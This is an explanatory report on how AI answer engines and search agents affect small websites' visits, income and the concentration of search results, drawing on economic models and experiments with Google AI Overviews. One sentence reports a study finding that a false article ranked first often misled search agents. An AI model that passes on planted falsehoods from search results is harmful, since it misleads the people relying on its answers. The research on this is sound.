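# AI agents, small websites and the concentration of web search results

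## How agents find pages and how small sites earn from visits

AI search means using an AI model to look things up on the web. An ordinary search engine returns a list of links, and the user picks one and reads the page. An answer engine, such as ChatGPT Search, Perplexity or Google's AI Mode, searches the web and writes an answer, usually with links to some of its sources. A search agent has more freedom. It writes its own queries, chooses which results to open, reads them, and repeats this until it can answer a question or finish a task such as booking a hotel. Answer engines and search agents can both use facts from a page without any person visiting it.

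Many websites depend on visits for income, and the people who run them, particularly the small ones, worry that AI search will take those visits away. Researchers have studied whether this is happening to small sites, whether some of them close as a result, and whether AI systems draw on fewer sites than ordinary search does. Agents are affected too, because an agent that relies on search for its facts can be no better informed than the pages its search returns, and it needs people to keep writing those pages.

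### One question, three routes

Suppose an orchid grower runs a small website about plant care, and someone wants to know whether to repot an orchid while it is in flower. The grower has a good page on this question.

Search engines look up pages in a search index, which is a stored copy of the web, rather than on the live web. A page enters the index only if a crawler (a program that fetches web pages automatically) finds it and the search company decides it is worth keeping. Otherwise, neither people nor AI agents will find the page by searching that index.

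If the person types the question into Google, the engine picks matching pages from the index, ranks them, and lists their titles, each with a short extract called a snippet. The person reads down the list and clicks on one or two. The grower misses out on a visit if the page ranks too low for anyone to scroll that far, or if the person sees it but clicks on another result. If the person does click on the grower's page, they may go on to look at the rest of the site.

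On some searches, Google puts an AI Overview, a summary written by AI, above the ordinary links. Fortune (2025) reported that the Pew Research Center found one on 18% of the Google searches it tracked in March 2025. The summary may draw on the grower's page and may link to it, but the person can now read the advice and leave without opening any outside website. A search that ends this way is called a zero-click search.

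The third route is through a search agent. Shah and Ozgur (2026) describe a simple version in *Synthetic Web*. The model has one tool that takes a query and returns ten results, each with a title, a snippet and the site's name, and another that fetches the full text of an article. The model reads the snippets, opens the articles that look useful, and can search again with different wording. It then writes an answer with an explanation and a stated level of confidence. Shah and Ozgur allowed up to 100 rounds and used an invented web of 15,476 articles on 77 sites so that they could control what the agents saw. Commercial systems vary in the details. Some suppliers, for example, sell agents text prepared for a model to read, which makes seeing a result harder to distinguish from opening it.

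A page can fail at the ranking step for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Shah and Ozgur's search tool combined two standard methods. The first, BM25, scores a page by how many of the query's words appear in it, giving rare words more weight. The second turns the query and the page into long lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and favours pages whose numbers are close to the query's. A grower's page that used the phrase "moving a plant in bloom to a bigger pot" instead of the query's words would score badly on the first method but probably well on the second.

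The agent then has to choose the page based on its snippet. Shah and Ozgur found that a false article ranked first was often enough to mislead an agent. An agent that opens the grower's page may use the fact but cite another page with the same advice, or cite nothing. Even if the answer cites the grower, the person who asked still has to click the link to visit the site.

Site owners cannot see most of these losses. Server logs record crawlers' fetches and people's visits, but not when a page ranked eleventh in a search or when an answer named the site without sending a visitor. If a system works from a stored copy of a page, the logs may not show a fetch either. So researchers measure different things, including citations, visits and crawler requests, and a site can do well on one measure and badly on another.

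### Who supplies the indexes

An agent can't find a page outside its supplier's index unless it already knows the address or comes across a link to it. Few companies have a large index. *Brave Sells Its Search Index To AI* (Manic, 2026) describes one such index, citing the New York Times as saying that Brave, a browser company with its own search engine, copied 30 billion pages and sold them to AI companies.

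Until 2025, developers without their own search index could use Microsoft's through the Bing Search APIs, interfaces that let a program request Bing's results as data for use in another product. Microsoft shut them down on August 11, 2025, with three months' notice, and directed customers to Grounding with Bing Search, which feeds web results to AI agents inside Azure, its cloud platform. PPC Land (2025) reported that the closure covered every tier and that the alternative cost 40% to 483% more. Bigger customers such as the search engine DuckDuckGo reportedly kept their access, according to Thurrott's *Microsoft is Retiring Bing Search APIs* (2025), so the change mainly affected small developers.

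By late 2026, other companies were also selling search to agents. AgentMarketIndex's *Search API pricing for AI agents* (2026) listed seven search services that an agent could call and pay for by card on November 26: Google Programmable Search, Brave, Tavily, Exa, Parallel, Perplexity and Firecrawl. Google's was open only to existing customers. Cloudflare, which already carries traffic for a great many websites, announced a search API in *Introducing Web Search API* (2026). It offers a choice of three suppliers: Exa, Ceramic.ai and Linkup. With Microsoft, that makes ten suppliers.

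Search prices are low. Brave (2026) charges $5 per 1,000 searches, and Sutter (2026), in *Exa 3.0 Search API Tops Perplexity, Brave and Parallel on 8 Benchmarks*, lists Exa's cheaper version at $4 per 1,000. An agent that runs twenty searches on Brave to answer one question therefore costs its owner ten cents in search fees. Since November 2026, the agent has been able to pay Brave itself. It sends a query, receives the price, signs a payment in a digital currency tied to the dollar, and resends the query with the payment attached. None of that money pays the orchid grower for a visit.

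Ten sellers may have fewer than ten indexes between them, because a seller can resell another company's results. SerpApi does this with Google's results. It uses automated tools to read Google's results pages (scraping) and sells the contents without Google's permission. Reddit has sued SerpApi, Perplexity and others over Reddit posts that it says reached Perplexity this way. Google has also sued SerpApi. Mike Masnick reported in July on Techdirt's *serpapi* page (2026) that a judge had dismissed Google's case but allowed Google to refile. Google had done so by mid-August, according to *ChatGPT's Index, GA Benchmarks, Google Refiles Complaint* (Southern, 2026).

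Google has meanwhile made scraping harder. Its result links normally contain the address of the page they lead to, but in August 2026 Google was replacing them with redirect links that hide the address, so a tool has to follow each link to learn where it goes. *Google forces rank trackers into 500 to 1,000 requests per query* (Rijo, 2026) describes the effect on companies that monitor where websites rank in Google's results. In September, *Google More Successful In Blocking Scrapers & Tracking Tools* (Schwartz, 2026) reported signs that the blocking was working better. In November, *Google Testing Sign In Protections After First Search* (Schwartz, 2026) described users who had to sign in after a single search. A Google executive replied that the company might be testing something but that he did not think the prompt was meant to appear so early.

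Brave complained that Google's redirects had pushed scrapers towards Brave's search engine, and *Brave Search to encrypt result links after Google's scraping crackdown* (Lekander, 2026) reported that Brave would start hiding its result addresses too. *NY Times Accuses Brave Of Scraping And Exploiting Content* (Montti, 2026) reported that the New York Times accuses Brave in a lawsuit of exploiting publishers' journalism by selling scraped content to AI companies. If the Times wins, Brave's index, one of the few independent ones open to any agent, could become smaller or more expensive.

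OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, uses both its own search technology and outside sources, according to InternetUA's *OpenAI заявила про стрімке зростання пошуку через ChatGPT* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on The Verge. For years, the owner of a small site could think of being findable online as being findable on Google. But an agent that searches Brave or Exa will find the site's pages only if that company has crawled them too.

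### How big AI search has become

In November 2026 Adam Fry, who leads ChatGPT as a consumer product, said that its "search-like queries" had reached roughly one-fifth of Google's search volume. He also said ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, up from a billion two months before. Schwartz (2026), in *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*, found the comparison surprising because Google reports record search volume. Both claims could be true if people are searching more in total.

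OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT handles about a fifth as many searches as Google is the company's own figure, and nobody outside can check it. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, note that OpenAI counts only requests that trigger a web search, which excludes requests such as defining a word, and that the source of the Google number is unknown. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* makes the same criticism of the comparison. Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing tools, quotes a Google figure from January 2025 of more than 5 trillion searches a year. A fifth of that is roughly a trillion a year, or nearly 3 billion a day. Ahrefs had earlier put ChatGPT at 12% of Google's volume, but it based that estimate on the number of prompts people typed, so the difference between the two percentages does not show a trend.

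If anything, the one-fifth figure understates how much machines use the search indexes. Fry's definition was "Every time you ask a question and go search the web", and one question to an agent can trigger many queries.

For comparison, the journalist who interviewed Fry put Bing's share of search at 5%, according to Schwartz. In August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", which brings it under the European Union's stricter rules for big platforms.

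### What a visit is worth

According to Shi and colleagues, visits give sites that supply information a chance to attract readers, customers and contributors. The orchid grower might depend on all three groups, which respond differently to AI search.

Advertising income is the most exposed to agents. Advertisers pay by the page view, so at hypothetical figures of 20,000 views a month and $10 per thousand views, the grower earns $200. If an agent reads the page and passes on the advice, no person sees the advertisement. Affiliate links, which pay a commission when a reader buys a recommended product, have the same weakness.

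Someone buying an orchid still has to reach a shop, although a written answer may influence which one. Fewer visits affect subscriptions after a delay. If one visitor in 200 signs up for a newsletter or a paid membership, a drop in visits this year means fewer new subscribers next year, and the owner may be slow to connect the two.

Some sites depend on work done by their visitors. Forums, wikis and free software projects get their content from people who came to read something, spotted a mistake or an unanswered question, and stayed to help. Such a site may decline when readers stop arriving, even if it carries no advertising.

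Some evidence suggests that how a site earns money affects how many visits it gets from AI search. Shi and colleagues grouped the websites that people reached from ChatGPT and from Google by how the sites earn money. Ad-supported sites' share of ChatGPT's referrals (visits that begin with a click in the search engine or AI system) was 27.5 percentage points smaller than their share of Google's. Non-profit and public sites, subscription sites, and software with a free basic version had a larger share of ChatGPT's referrals than of Google's. Sites that earn money from transactions had a smaller share, which is a little unexpected if shops are supposed to be safe from losing visits to AI search. Perhaps people asked ChatGPT fewer shopping questions in the period studied, which ended in July 2025. The comparison measures clicks, which depend on what people asked as well as on how the system answered.

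AI bots can also raise a small site's running costs while its income is falling. An article on Techdirt's *open web* page (2026) defends automated access to public web pages but concedes that AI bots can slow websites down or knock them offline, and that some sites may not have the money to upgrade.

### Two ways AI search changes visits

AI search affects a website through the referrals it sends and through the ordinary searches it replaces. Shi and colleagues build their study around this division, and simple arithmetic shows why both halves are needed. A site's visits from search are

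V = S × c + A × r

where S is the number of ordinary searches in which the site could appear, c the average number of visits it gets from each, A the number of AI sessions on the same subjects, and r the visits it gets from each of those. A person who asks ChatGPT and not Google moves from S to A. An AI Overview works differently. The search still takes place, so S stays the same, and any harm comes through a lower c.

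Suppose people make 10,000 searches a month for orchids in flower, and 4% of them lead to a visit to a grower's site, for a total of 400 visits. If 2,000 of those searches move to an answer engine, the grower loses 80 visits but gets some back, depending on r, the share of answer engine searches that lead to a visit. The grower breaks even only if r is also 4%.

The ratio of r to c is hard to estimate, even with good data. Shi and colleagues used records of the web addresses that a large panel of American households visited on desktop computers between October 2024 and July 2025. They found at least one visit to an outside site for 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions and 31.1% of Google queries. At that ratio, the grower would regain about 14 of the 80 lost visits. But the same study counts 168,111 referral visits from 409,133 ChatGPT sessions, or 0.41 per session, compared with 0.51 per Google query.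 At that ratio, the grower would regain about 64. Either a few ChatGPT sessions each led to many clicks, or some of the visits could not be matched to a session. The percentages measure how often a session or query leads to any outside visit, so they are a poor guide to the volume of traffic.

A session also differs from a query, since one conversation can replace several searches, or none, as when someone asks for help with a letter. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this and compare the two services as people actually used them.

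The evidence on total traffic is clearer. The study's counts imply that Google sent 187 times as many visits as ChatGPT, and Ahrefs, also using 2025 data, found a ratio of 190. So in 2025, a small site that lost visits from ordinary search could not expect ChatGPT to replace them, even if ChatGPT linked to it often. ChatGPT has grown a lot since then, and the ratio has probably fallen.

An AI answer may replace a search, or it may prompt one by introducing a topic or product that the person then looks up. The effect depends largely on what the person wants. An AI answer can fully provide a calculation, a draft or a product comparison, while a video or a discussion among hobbyists exists only on the site that hosts it. A site can therefore receive a large share of AI referrals and still lose visits overall if it relied on searches that AI answers can replace.

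### Measuring concentration

Concentration means how far visits, or citations in AI answers, gather on a few sites. The usual measure is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, or HHI. Take each site's share of the total, square it, and add up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

If ten sites each get a tenth of the visits, the index is 10 × 0.1² = 0.10. If one site gets half and five others get a tenth each, it is 0.5² + 5 × 0.1² = 0.30. Some authors use percentages instead of fractions, which makes these values 1,000 and 3,000 on a scale that ends at 10,000. Because the shares are squared, a dominant site raises the index sharply, while the long tail, the many sites with few visits each, barely affects it.

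One divided by the HHI gives the "effective number" of sites, which is the number of equal-sized sites that would produce the same index. It is 10 in the first case and 3.3 in the second, although the second has six sites.

Shi and colleagues use a version that runs from zero for perfect equality to one for a single dominant site, whatever the number of sites:

H* = (HHI − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)

On this corrected measure, the ten equal sites score 0 and the six unequal ones 0.16. In the household data, it was 0.0055 for ChatGPT's referrals and 0.0191 for Google's, so ChatGPT's were more spread out. The correction makes little difference with so many sites, so these values correspond to roughly 180 and 50 equal-sized sites, respectively. The data cover clicks, so they don't show how many sites ChatGPT read or cited.

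The Gini index measures inequality, from 0 when all sites have equal shares to nearly 1 when one site has everything. It is half the average difference in share between all pairs of sites, including each site paired with itself, divided by the average share. The ten equal sites have a Gini of 0, and the six unequal ones have a Gini of 0.33.

The Gini and the HHI can disagree, which matters when comparing studies. If two sites each get half the visits, the Gini is 0, meaning perfect equality, but the HHI is 0.50, meaning very high concentration. The Gini also depends on whether the researcher includes sites with no visits. Adding four such sites to the group of six raises the Gini from 0.33 to 0.60 but leaves the HHI at 0.30. A study that counts only the sites an AI system cited will therefore report a lower Gini than one that counts every site it could have cited.

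Measured concentration also depends on whether visits are pooled across people or counted for each person separately. If ten people each visit only one site, and each a different one, every person's HHI is 1, the maximum, but the group's HHI is 0.10. Shi and colleagues found a mild form of this. Across all households together, ChatGPT's referrals were less concentrated than Google's. But in weeks when a household followed at least five links from each service, its visits from ChatGPT were more concentrated than its visits from Google.

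## Economic theory on when fewer visits mean fewer pages

A site that loses visits may go on publishing for years, so a fall in traffic does not by itself mean that agents will have fewer pages to read. The argument that it will has five steps: answers replace visits, sites earn less, small sites stop publishing, the stock of independent pages shrinks, and later answers get worse because they have less to draw on. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) makes a version of this argument, in which AI models combine information that other people produce, so the businesses that pay for new knowledge could collapse if publishers' traffic falls too far. The paper adds that establishing whether AI search displaces publishers' traffic will take more causal research.

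Each step has its own condition. Answers replace visits only if people would otherwise have clicked, and if they trust the answer enough to stop there. *AI Information Synthesis and Content Polarization* (2026) models this and finds three possible outcomes, depending on how reliable the AI is. In one of them nobody uses the AI and publishers behave as if it did not exist. (The model rules out by assumption the case in which AI displaces publishers altogether.)

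Lost visits reduce a site's income only if that income depends on them. Lower income stops publication only if it falls below what keeps the owner writing and the owner has no cheaper way to continue. The number of pages falls only if newcomers do not replace the people who leave, and answers get worse only if the lost pages held something the surviving ones lack. If ten sites give the same advice about repotting orchids, an agent loses little when nine of them close, though it can no longer check the tenth against the others. But if one grower's site has the only record of how a rare species behaves in cultivation, losing it would make answers about that species much worse.

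### One site's accounts

A hypothetical site gets 100,000 visits a month, 70% of them from search. It earns $20 per thousand visits, or $2,000 a month, and costs $1,500 to run, leaving the owner a $500 profit. If AI answers reduce its search visits by 60%, the site loses 42,000 visits. The remaining 58,000 bring in $1,160, so the owner loses $340 a month. The site breaks even at 75,000 visits, which it reaches after losing 25,000, or about 36% of its search visits.

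The general rule is

largest affordable loss of search visits = profit margin / share of visits from search

which here is 25% / 70%. Now suppose a large site has 10 million visits a month, the same earnings per visit and the same 25% margin, but gets only a quarter of its visits from search. The same 60% loss costs it 15% of its traffic. Its monthly profit falls from $50,000 to $20,000, and it would have to lose every one of its search visits before it only broke even.

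The large site survives because most of its readers don't come from search, not because of its size. A small site with a loyal newsletter audience would be just as safe. The theory predicts more trouble for small sites only if they depend more on search or have thinner margins than large ones, which has to be checked against traffic records.

The outcome also depends on what the $1,500 pays for. Suppose $100 of it is hosting and $1,400 is the owner's pay for writing new pages. After the loss of traffic, an owner who stops writing does better to leave the site up than to close it, because it still brings in $1,160 and costs only $100 to host, at least until the pages go out of date. A count of websites that have closed could therefore miss much of the damage, and agents would keep finding the site's pages with no sign that nobody was maintaining them.

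### Whether search favours pages that are already popular

The fear that search engines harm small sites is much older than AI answers. Cho and Roy (2004), in *Impact Of Search Engines On Page Popularity*, downloaded 154 websites twice, seven months apart, and counted the links to 7.8 million pages that appeared in both downloads. The 20% of pages with the most links at the start gained more than 70% of the new links, while the bottom 60% gained practically none.

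Popular pages might attract links without any help from search engines, so Cho and Roy compared two imaginary webs. In the first, people find pages only by following links, and a page's visits are proportional to its popularity, meaning the share of web users who like it. In the second, people find pages only through a search engine that ranks them by popularity. Cho and Roy estimated from search logs and link data that visits in the second web would be proportional to popularity raised to the power 9/4. A page that 90% of people like would get 140 times as many visits as one that 10% like, instead of nine times as many. A good new page took 25 units of time to become popular in the first web and 66 times as long, 1,650 units, in the second.

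That figure rests on the assumption that everyone sees the same results in the same order. Fortunato, Flammini and colleagues (2006) dropped this assumption in *Topical interests and the mitigation of search engine bias*. A typical query matches only a small part of the web, so a page with few links can still rank first for its own subject. They compared links and traffic for 28,164 pages. In Cho and Roy's model, a page with ten times the links should get about 178 times the visits. Over the range where a simple curve fits the data, it got about six times the visits, less than the ten times that link-following alone would produce. A model with varied queries reproduced the pattern. The traffic data came from people who had installed one company's browser toolbar, and the result is an average, because pages with similar numbers of links differed widely.

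The two papers suggest opposite effects from AI search. People ask answer engines specific questions, which should help specialist sites. But if the engine uses only a few pages for each answer, a site that once got some clicks as the seventh search result may get none.

Individual customers can buy a wider range of products even as total sales become more concentrated. Fleder and Hosanagar (2009), in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, simulated a shop with 50 customers and 50 products, before and after it began to recommend what similar customers had bought. Over 1,000 runs, the average Gini index of sales rose from 0.72 to 0.81. When the recommendations gave popular products less weight, the average customer bought 1.83 different products instead of 1.67. The index still rose to 0.74, because customers often discovered the same new products as each other. In the household data from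 Shi and colleagues, by contrast, ChatGPT's referrals were more spread out in total but more concentrated within a household.

Fleder and Hosanagar also show that the effect of recommendations depends on what they replace. When customers chose from a list of the five best-sellers, the Gini was 0.85, so a shop that replaced such a list with either kind of recommendation would spread its sales more evenly. AI answers mostly replace ranked search results that already favour some sites heavily, so they could be quite concentrated and still spread visits more evenly than those results do. The simulation kept all 50 products on sale throughout, so it doesn't cover closures.

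### When somebody else repackages the page

News publishers now make the same complaint about AI that they made about aggregators, sites such as Google News that collect headlines and short extracts. *Media, Aggregators and the Link Economy* (Dellarocas, Katona and Rand, 2012) models sites that compete for readers and can either write an article or link to someone else's. In the model, better articles cost more to write, and links are free. Each site's share of readers equals the quality of what it offers, whether its own or linked, divided by the total quality on offer, including outside alternatives such as television.

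Suppose site A has an article of quality 2, sites B and C have articles of quality 1, and the outside alternative is also worth 1. A attracts 40% of readers and B 20%. If B links to A's article, B's readers can get quality 2 as well, and A and B each attract a third. A loses some of the readers who used to start there but gains those who click through from B, so the link can leave A better or worse off. It may also spare B the expense of writing a poorer version of the same story. Dellarocas and colleagues found that content sites have to compete harder when aggregators link to only some of the available content.

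An answer engine takes readers from site A, as site B does, but few of them click through to A. Those click-throughs are the only thing that could make the arrangement worthwhile for A.

Some sites rely on visitors to write their content as well as to provide income. *Braess's Paradox of Generative AI* (Taitler and Ben-Porat, 2024) studies a question-and-answer forum that competes with an AI model. Braess's paradox is that adding a road to a network can make journeys longer. In the paper's model, users choose between the forum and the AI in each round. The forum is more useful when more people use it, and the AI becomes less useful the longer its owner goes without training it on new data.

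In the paper's worked example, a full forum gives each user a benefit of 1 per round. A freshly trained AI gives 3, but this halves every round until the company retrains it. If everyone starts with the AI and the company never retrains it, users get 3 in the first round but only about 0.64 in the third, because the AI is out of date and the forum has emptied. Their total benefit after six rounds is still slightly higher than the forum alone would have given them, but after seven it is lower.

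In this example, a company that maximises its revenue would retrain its AI six times in twenty rounds, and users would end up better off than if the AI had never existed. The paradox arises only with other values. If an empty forum is worthless to users, even an outdated AI keeps them, so the company has no reason to pay for training. Taitler and Ben-Porat prove that this can happen but don't estimate how often it would. Their model also suits a chatbot that answers from its training data better than it suits an answer engine, which can fetch a page published the same day but still depends on someone writing it.

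### Narrower knowledge without closures

Answers could get worse even if every site stayed open. Peterson, quoted in *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026), calls this knowledge collapse, a "progressive narrowing" of the information available to people. As *Doom Researching* (2026) summarises the mechanism, AI models tend to produce text that is typical of their training data. People who rely on the models mostly encounter those typical ideas and repeat them in their own writing, which is then used to train the next models. This process does not depend on advertising, so protecting publishers' income would not stop it.

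In a 2026 model by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, AI does harm by reducing people's effort to learn. Someone who studies a problem also adds a little to what everyone knows, and a good AI answer removes the reason to study it. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) accepts that the risk is real but objects that a collapse in shared knowledge depends on how sharply people's effort drops in response to AI, which the model does not measure. It also objects that the model assumes AI cannot create general knowledge, an assumption that is getting harder to defend.

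Both arguments resemble Rogers' paradox, an older result about learning by imitation. Copying takes less effort than finding things out first-hand, but copied knowledge goes out of date, so copying is worthwhile only while enough other people keep finding things out. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) reports that Collins and colleagues simulated a population that could also copy from an AI, and the paradox remained. It disappeared once people whose copied answer had failed could learn for themselves. An agent can do something similar when it writes code, because it can run the code to see whether it works, but it can't test a nursery's opening hours this way.

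### A model of the whole chain

In *When Search Eats the Web*, Peyronnet (2026) connects the steps in a single model. He treats the pages that AI crawlers can read like a fish stock, which renews itself but can run out. The main quantity is the extraction rate, e, the share of a page's value that an answer engine keeps without sending a visit back. The rate is 0 for an ordinary search engine and 1 for an engine that sends no visits.

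As the rate rises, some publishers block AI crawlers. A publisher whose content has quality θ earns

r(1 − e)θ if it stays open, and ωθ − κ if it blocks

where r is what search traffic pays per unit of quality, ω is what alternatives such as subscriptions pay, and κ is the fixed cost of blocking. The income from alternatives grows with quality and the cost does not, so the best publishers block first and the pages that remain are worse on average. Publishers that stay open earn less, and Peyronnet assumes that they produce less in proportion. They also move towards material that dates quickly, such as live data, because durable pages are the easiest for an engine to exploit. The stock survives as long as new material can outpace the loss of value in old material. Above a certain extraction rate it cannot, and the stock dwindles to nothing.

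An engine whose operator cares about the long-run quality of its answers will stay below that threshold. But when several engines share the same pages, each one bears the full loss from its own restraint and gets only part of the benefit. Peyronnet works through an example in which the threshold is about 0.74. The table gives the extraction rate that far-sighted engines settle on and the resulting stock of readable pages, calculated from the model's formula as a fraction of the most the web could hold.

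| Engines | Extraction rate | Stock of readable pages |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary search only) | 0 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| 6 to 17 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| 50 | 0.72 | 0.14 |

The rate stays at 0.70 for a while because the best publishers start to block at that point. Peyronnet chose the inputs to illustrate the model, so the direction of the changes is more informative than the numbers. Short-sighted engines, which consider only the answers they can give today, do more damage. With these inputs, the model implies that if there are seven or more such engines, each does best by sending no visits, and the stock disappears.

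Users in the model do not restrain extraction, because they always prefer the direct answer. That preference is reasonable, since one person's click will not save a website. Yet in the long run, users would be best served by an extraction rate no higher than the one a single far-sighted engine would choose. At every point, a little more extraction makes users happier with the pages that exist that day, so a company that adjusts its product according to user satisfaction gets no warning as the threshold approaches.

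The model is less informative about small sites because its publishers differ in quality but not in size, and they never close. Presumably, a fixed cost of blocking crawlers would burden a small site more, so the site would stay open to them and earn less. The model also ties all new material to income, which excludes hobbyists, and allows publishers only a few responses. *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems* (2026) considers another, in which publishers rewrite their pages so that AI answers will cite them.

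Still, Peyronnet's treatment of blocking matters for agents. When a publisher moves behind a paywall, an agent without a subscription loses the page just as it would if the site had closed, even though the publisher is doing fine as a business and its subscribers can still read it.

### Replies to the argument

Many people do not run their websites for advertising money. If they would write anyway, lower income does not lead them to publish less, and the third step of the chain does not hold for them. But unpaid writers often want readers. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026), a study of Wikipedia, which carries no advertising, argues that a smaller audience may weaken the recognition that motivates people to contribute. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) adds that website owners will no longer know how many people saw their work, and that non-profit organisations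 will find it harder to attract donations. The objection is strongest for people who would keep notes without an audience, and for institutions that publish as part of their job. One could test it by comparing hobby sites with advertising-funded sites that lost a similar share of their search visits. If the hobby sites kept adding pages at their old rate while the others cut back, the objection would hold for hobby sites.

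AI also makes publishing cheaper. If it cut the invented site's costs from $1,500 to $1,000 a month, the site would break even at 50,000 visits, so it could lose 71% of its search traffic and still cover its costs. At 58,000 visits it would make a profit of $160. This too would break the chain at its third step, because the owner could afford to continue.

Pages that are cheaper to produce may be less useful to an agent, however. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026) models creators who can all use the same AI generator, and finds that none of them strictly prefers to work by hand. The mix of content shifts as a result, unless the generator's output matches the original mix exactly. A grower who uses AI to tidy up notes on real plants still adds something to the web, but a page that only rewords other pages adds nothing and may even do harm. In *RAG Collapse* (Druck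 and Smith, 2026), models retrieved articles based on their own earlier answers, and 79.6% of 1,528 simulations ended with essentially the same response every time. A rising number of pages would therefore not be enough to confirm this reply. Researchers would need to find that small sites were still publishing as many original measurements, photographs and first-hand reports as before.

Subscriptions or licences could replace the lost income, in which case the second step in the chain would not hold. The invented site needs another $340 a month to break even, which 68 subscribers paying $5 a month would provide. That seems achievable with 58,000 visits a month. But if the owner puts the pages behind a paywall to get those subscribers, agents lose access and the stock of readable pages still shrinks.

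Licences avoid that problem because the AI company pays to read the pages. At an invented price of a tenth of a cent per page read, the site would need 340,000 paid reads a month, nearly six times its remaining human visits. A small site also has little power to negotiate a higher price, because losing it would barely affect an answer engine. For this reason, Peyronnet suggests collective bargaining, as well as licences that pay for new material instead of the archive. Even then, each engine would gain by extracting more than its rivals, so payment works best with some limit on extraction.

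Payment can also have the opposite of its intended effect, according to *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026). In the paper's model, a platform sells both human work and AI-generated work, and earns less on the human work. It sells as much AI content as it can without driving creators away, so a payment that keeps them there can let it sell more AI content. The licensing reply would have support if small sites kept up their total income as visits fell and crawlers could still read those sites' new pages.

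Finally, an answer engine needs sources, so its owner has a reason to keep them publishing. A company that acted on this would send more visits or pay for new pages, which would break the chain at one of its first two steps. Taitler and Ben-Porat's worked example and Peyronnet's case of a single far-sighted engine give this argument some support, but competition weakens it. Peyronnet notes that if engines differ in size, the effect depends on how concentrated the market is rather than on the number of engines. One dominant company would suffer most of the damage it caused, so it would have more reason to hold back than any of ten equal rivals. Regulators who increase competition in search could therefore weaken this incentive.

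Even a dominant company has no reason to save every site. It needs enough good pages to answer questions about orchids, and one well-funded site might be enough. The reply would gain support if AI companies raised referrals or paid small publishers for new work before a court or regulator required it. It would lose support if they kept reducing referrals in subjects where their engines were running short of good pages.

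## Experiments that hide AI summaries from searchers

The argument that AI answers will lead to fewer web pages assumes that some people don't visit a site because they have read an AI answer. Comparing searches with and without an AI Overview cannot prove this, because Google decides which searches get one. People might click less on those searches anyway, for example because they only wanted a date or a definition. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) makes this comparison using browsing records and, for that reason, draws no causal conclusion.

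In 2026 two teams of researchers avoided the problem by changing what randomly chosen people saw on Google and counting their clicks. The experiments measured how many visits sites get from each ordinary search, but not how many searches have moved from Google to ChatGPT.

### Removing the overview unnoticed

For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited Americans through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Participants had to use a desktop computer, with Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser. They installed a browser extension that checked their previous 20 days of browsing and excluded anyone who had barely used the web. According to PPC Land, 3,710 people started the screening and 1,065 took part. The researchers also excluded 19 people who rate search results for Google. In their preregistration, *AI Summaries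 and Online Search Behavior* (2026), they had planned for about 1,500 participants.

The researchers assigned people at random to three groups for two weeks in January and February 2026. A control group of 396 used Google as normal. The extension removed every AI Overview for another 374 people and moved the other results up to fill the gap. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode for every search.

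More than 95% of people in the first two groups either noticed no change or weren't sure. Radsch (2026), who discussed the paper with Sen at a seminar, reports in *No Cure Without Evidence?* that only one participant thought the study was about AI Overviews.

The extension also recorded when Google would have shown an overview to someone in the group without them. Agarwal and Sen could therefore compare the same kind of search with and without its overview. These are the results from their April 2026 draft, which covers 70,132 searches:

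| Type of search | Measure | Control group | Group without overviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google produced an overview | Clicks to outside sites, per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Google produced an overview | Zero-click searches | 72% | 54% |
| Google produced no overview | Clicks to outside sites, per search | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Google produced no overview | Zero-click searches | 50% | 47% |

The bottom two rows are a check on the method, because the extension had nothing to remove on those searches and the groups should have behaved alike. The small differences between them are within what chance would produce. Clicks on advertisements and on Google's own links also hardly changed, although those estimates are less precise.

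In June the researchers revised the paper and reported that overviews reduce clicks by 39.8%. PPC Land gives the revised averages as 0.37 clicks with an overview and 0.62 without, so the reduction is measured from the level without overviews. Removing overviews raises clicks from 0.37 to 0.62, or by about 68%. In the revised paper, zero-click searches make up 73% of searches with an overview and 54% without, a difference of 19 percentage points, which is an increase of about a third when overviews are shown.

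A comparison without random assignment would have given nearly the same answer. Within the control group alone, searches with an overview got 40% fewer clicks than searches without one. The experimental estimate, from the same draft, was 38% fewer. So in this sample, without the overviews, people would have clicked almost as often on the searches Google picked for them as on other searches. That may not hold for other samples or for periods when Google picked differently.

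After the two weeks, the researchers swapped the groups, restoring overviews for people who had been without them and hiding them from the control group. About 60% of participants had kept the extension. Sen told Seufert in *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks* that the results were consistent, with people clicking more when they had no overviews.

### Which results lose the clicks

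Almost all of the effect came from overviews at the very top of the page. There, people made 0.32 clicks per search with the overview and 0.60 without it. When the overview was lower down, they made 0.68 with it and 0.69 without it. More than 80% of overviews were at the top according to the April draft, and more than 87% according to the June revision.

The likely explanation is that people read from the top and many do not scroll far. An overview in first place may answer the question before they reach a link, and it pushes the links down the page. If the overview comes after some ordinary results, people have already had a chance to click on those. But Google chose the positions, and the searches differed in other ways. Even with every overview removed, people clicked a little less on searches where one would have appeared at the top (0.60 against 0.69). An experiment would have to vary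 the position of overviews at random to measure how much position alone matters.

When the overview was at the top, clicks on the first ordinary result fell from 0.23 per search to 0.12, on the second from 0.09 to 0.04, and on the third from 0.05 to 0.02. Those three results account for about two-thirds of the lost clicks, mainly because they got the most clicks to begin with. Suppose 1,000 people search for advice on repotting orchids. A grower's page in first place would get about 230 visits without an overview and 120 with one. In third place, it would get about 50 without and 20 with. The page would lose more visits in first place, but the rounded figures suggest it would lose at least as large a share of its visits in third.

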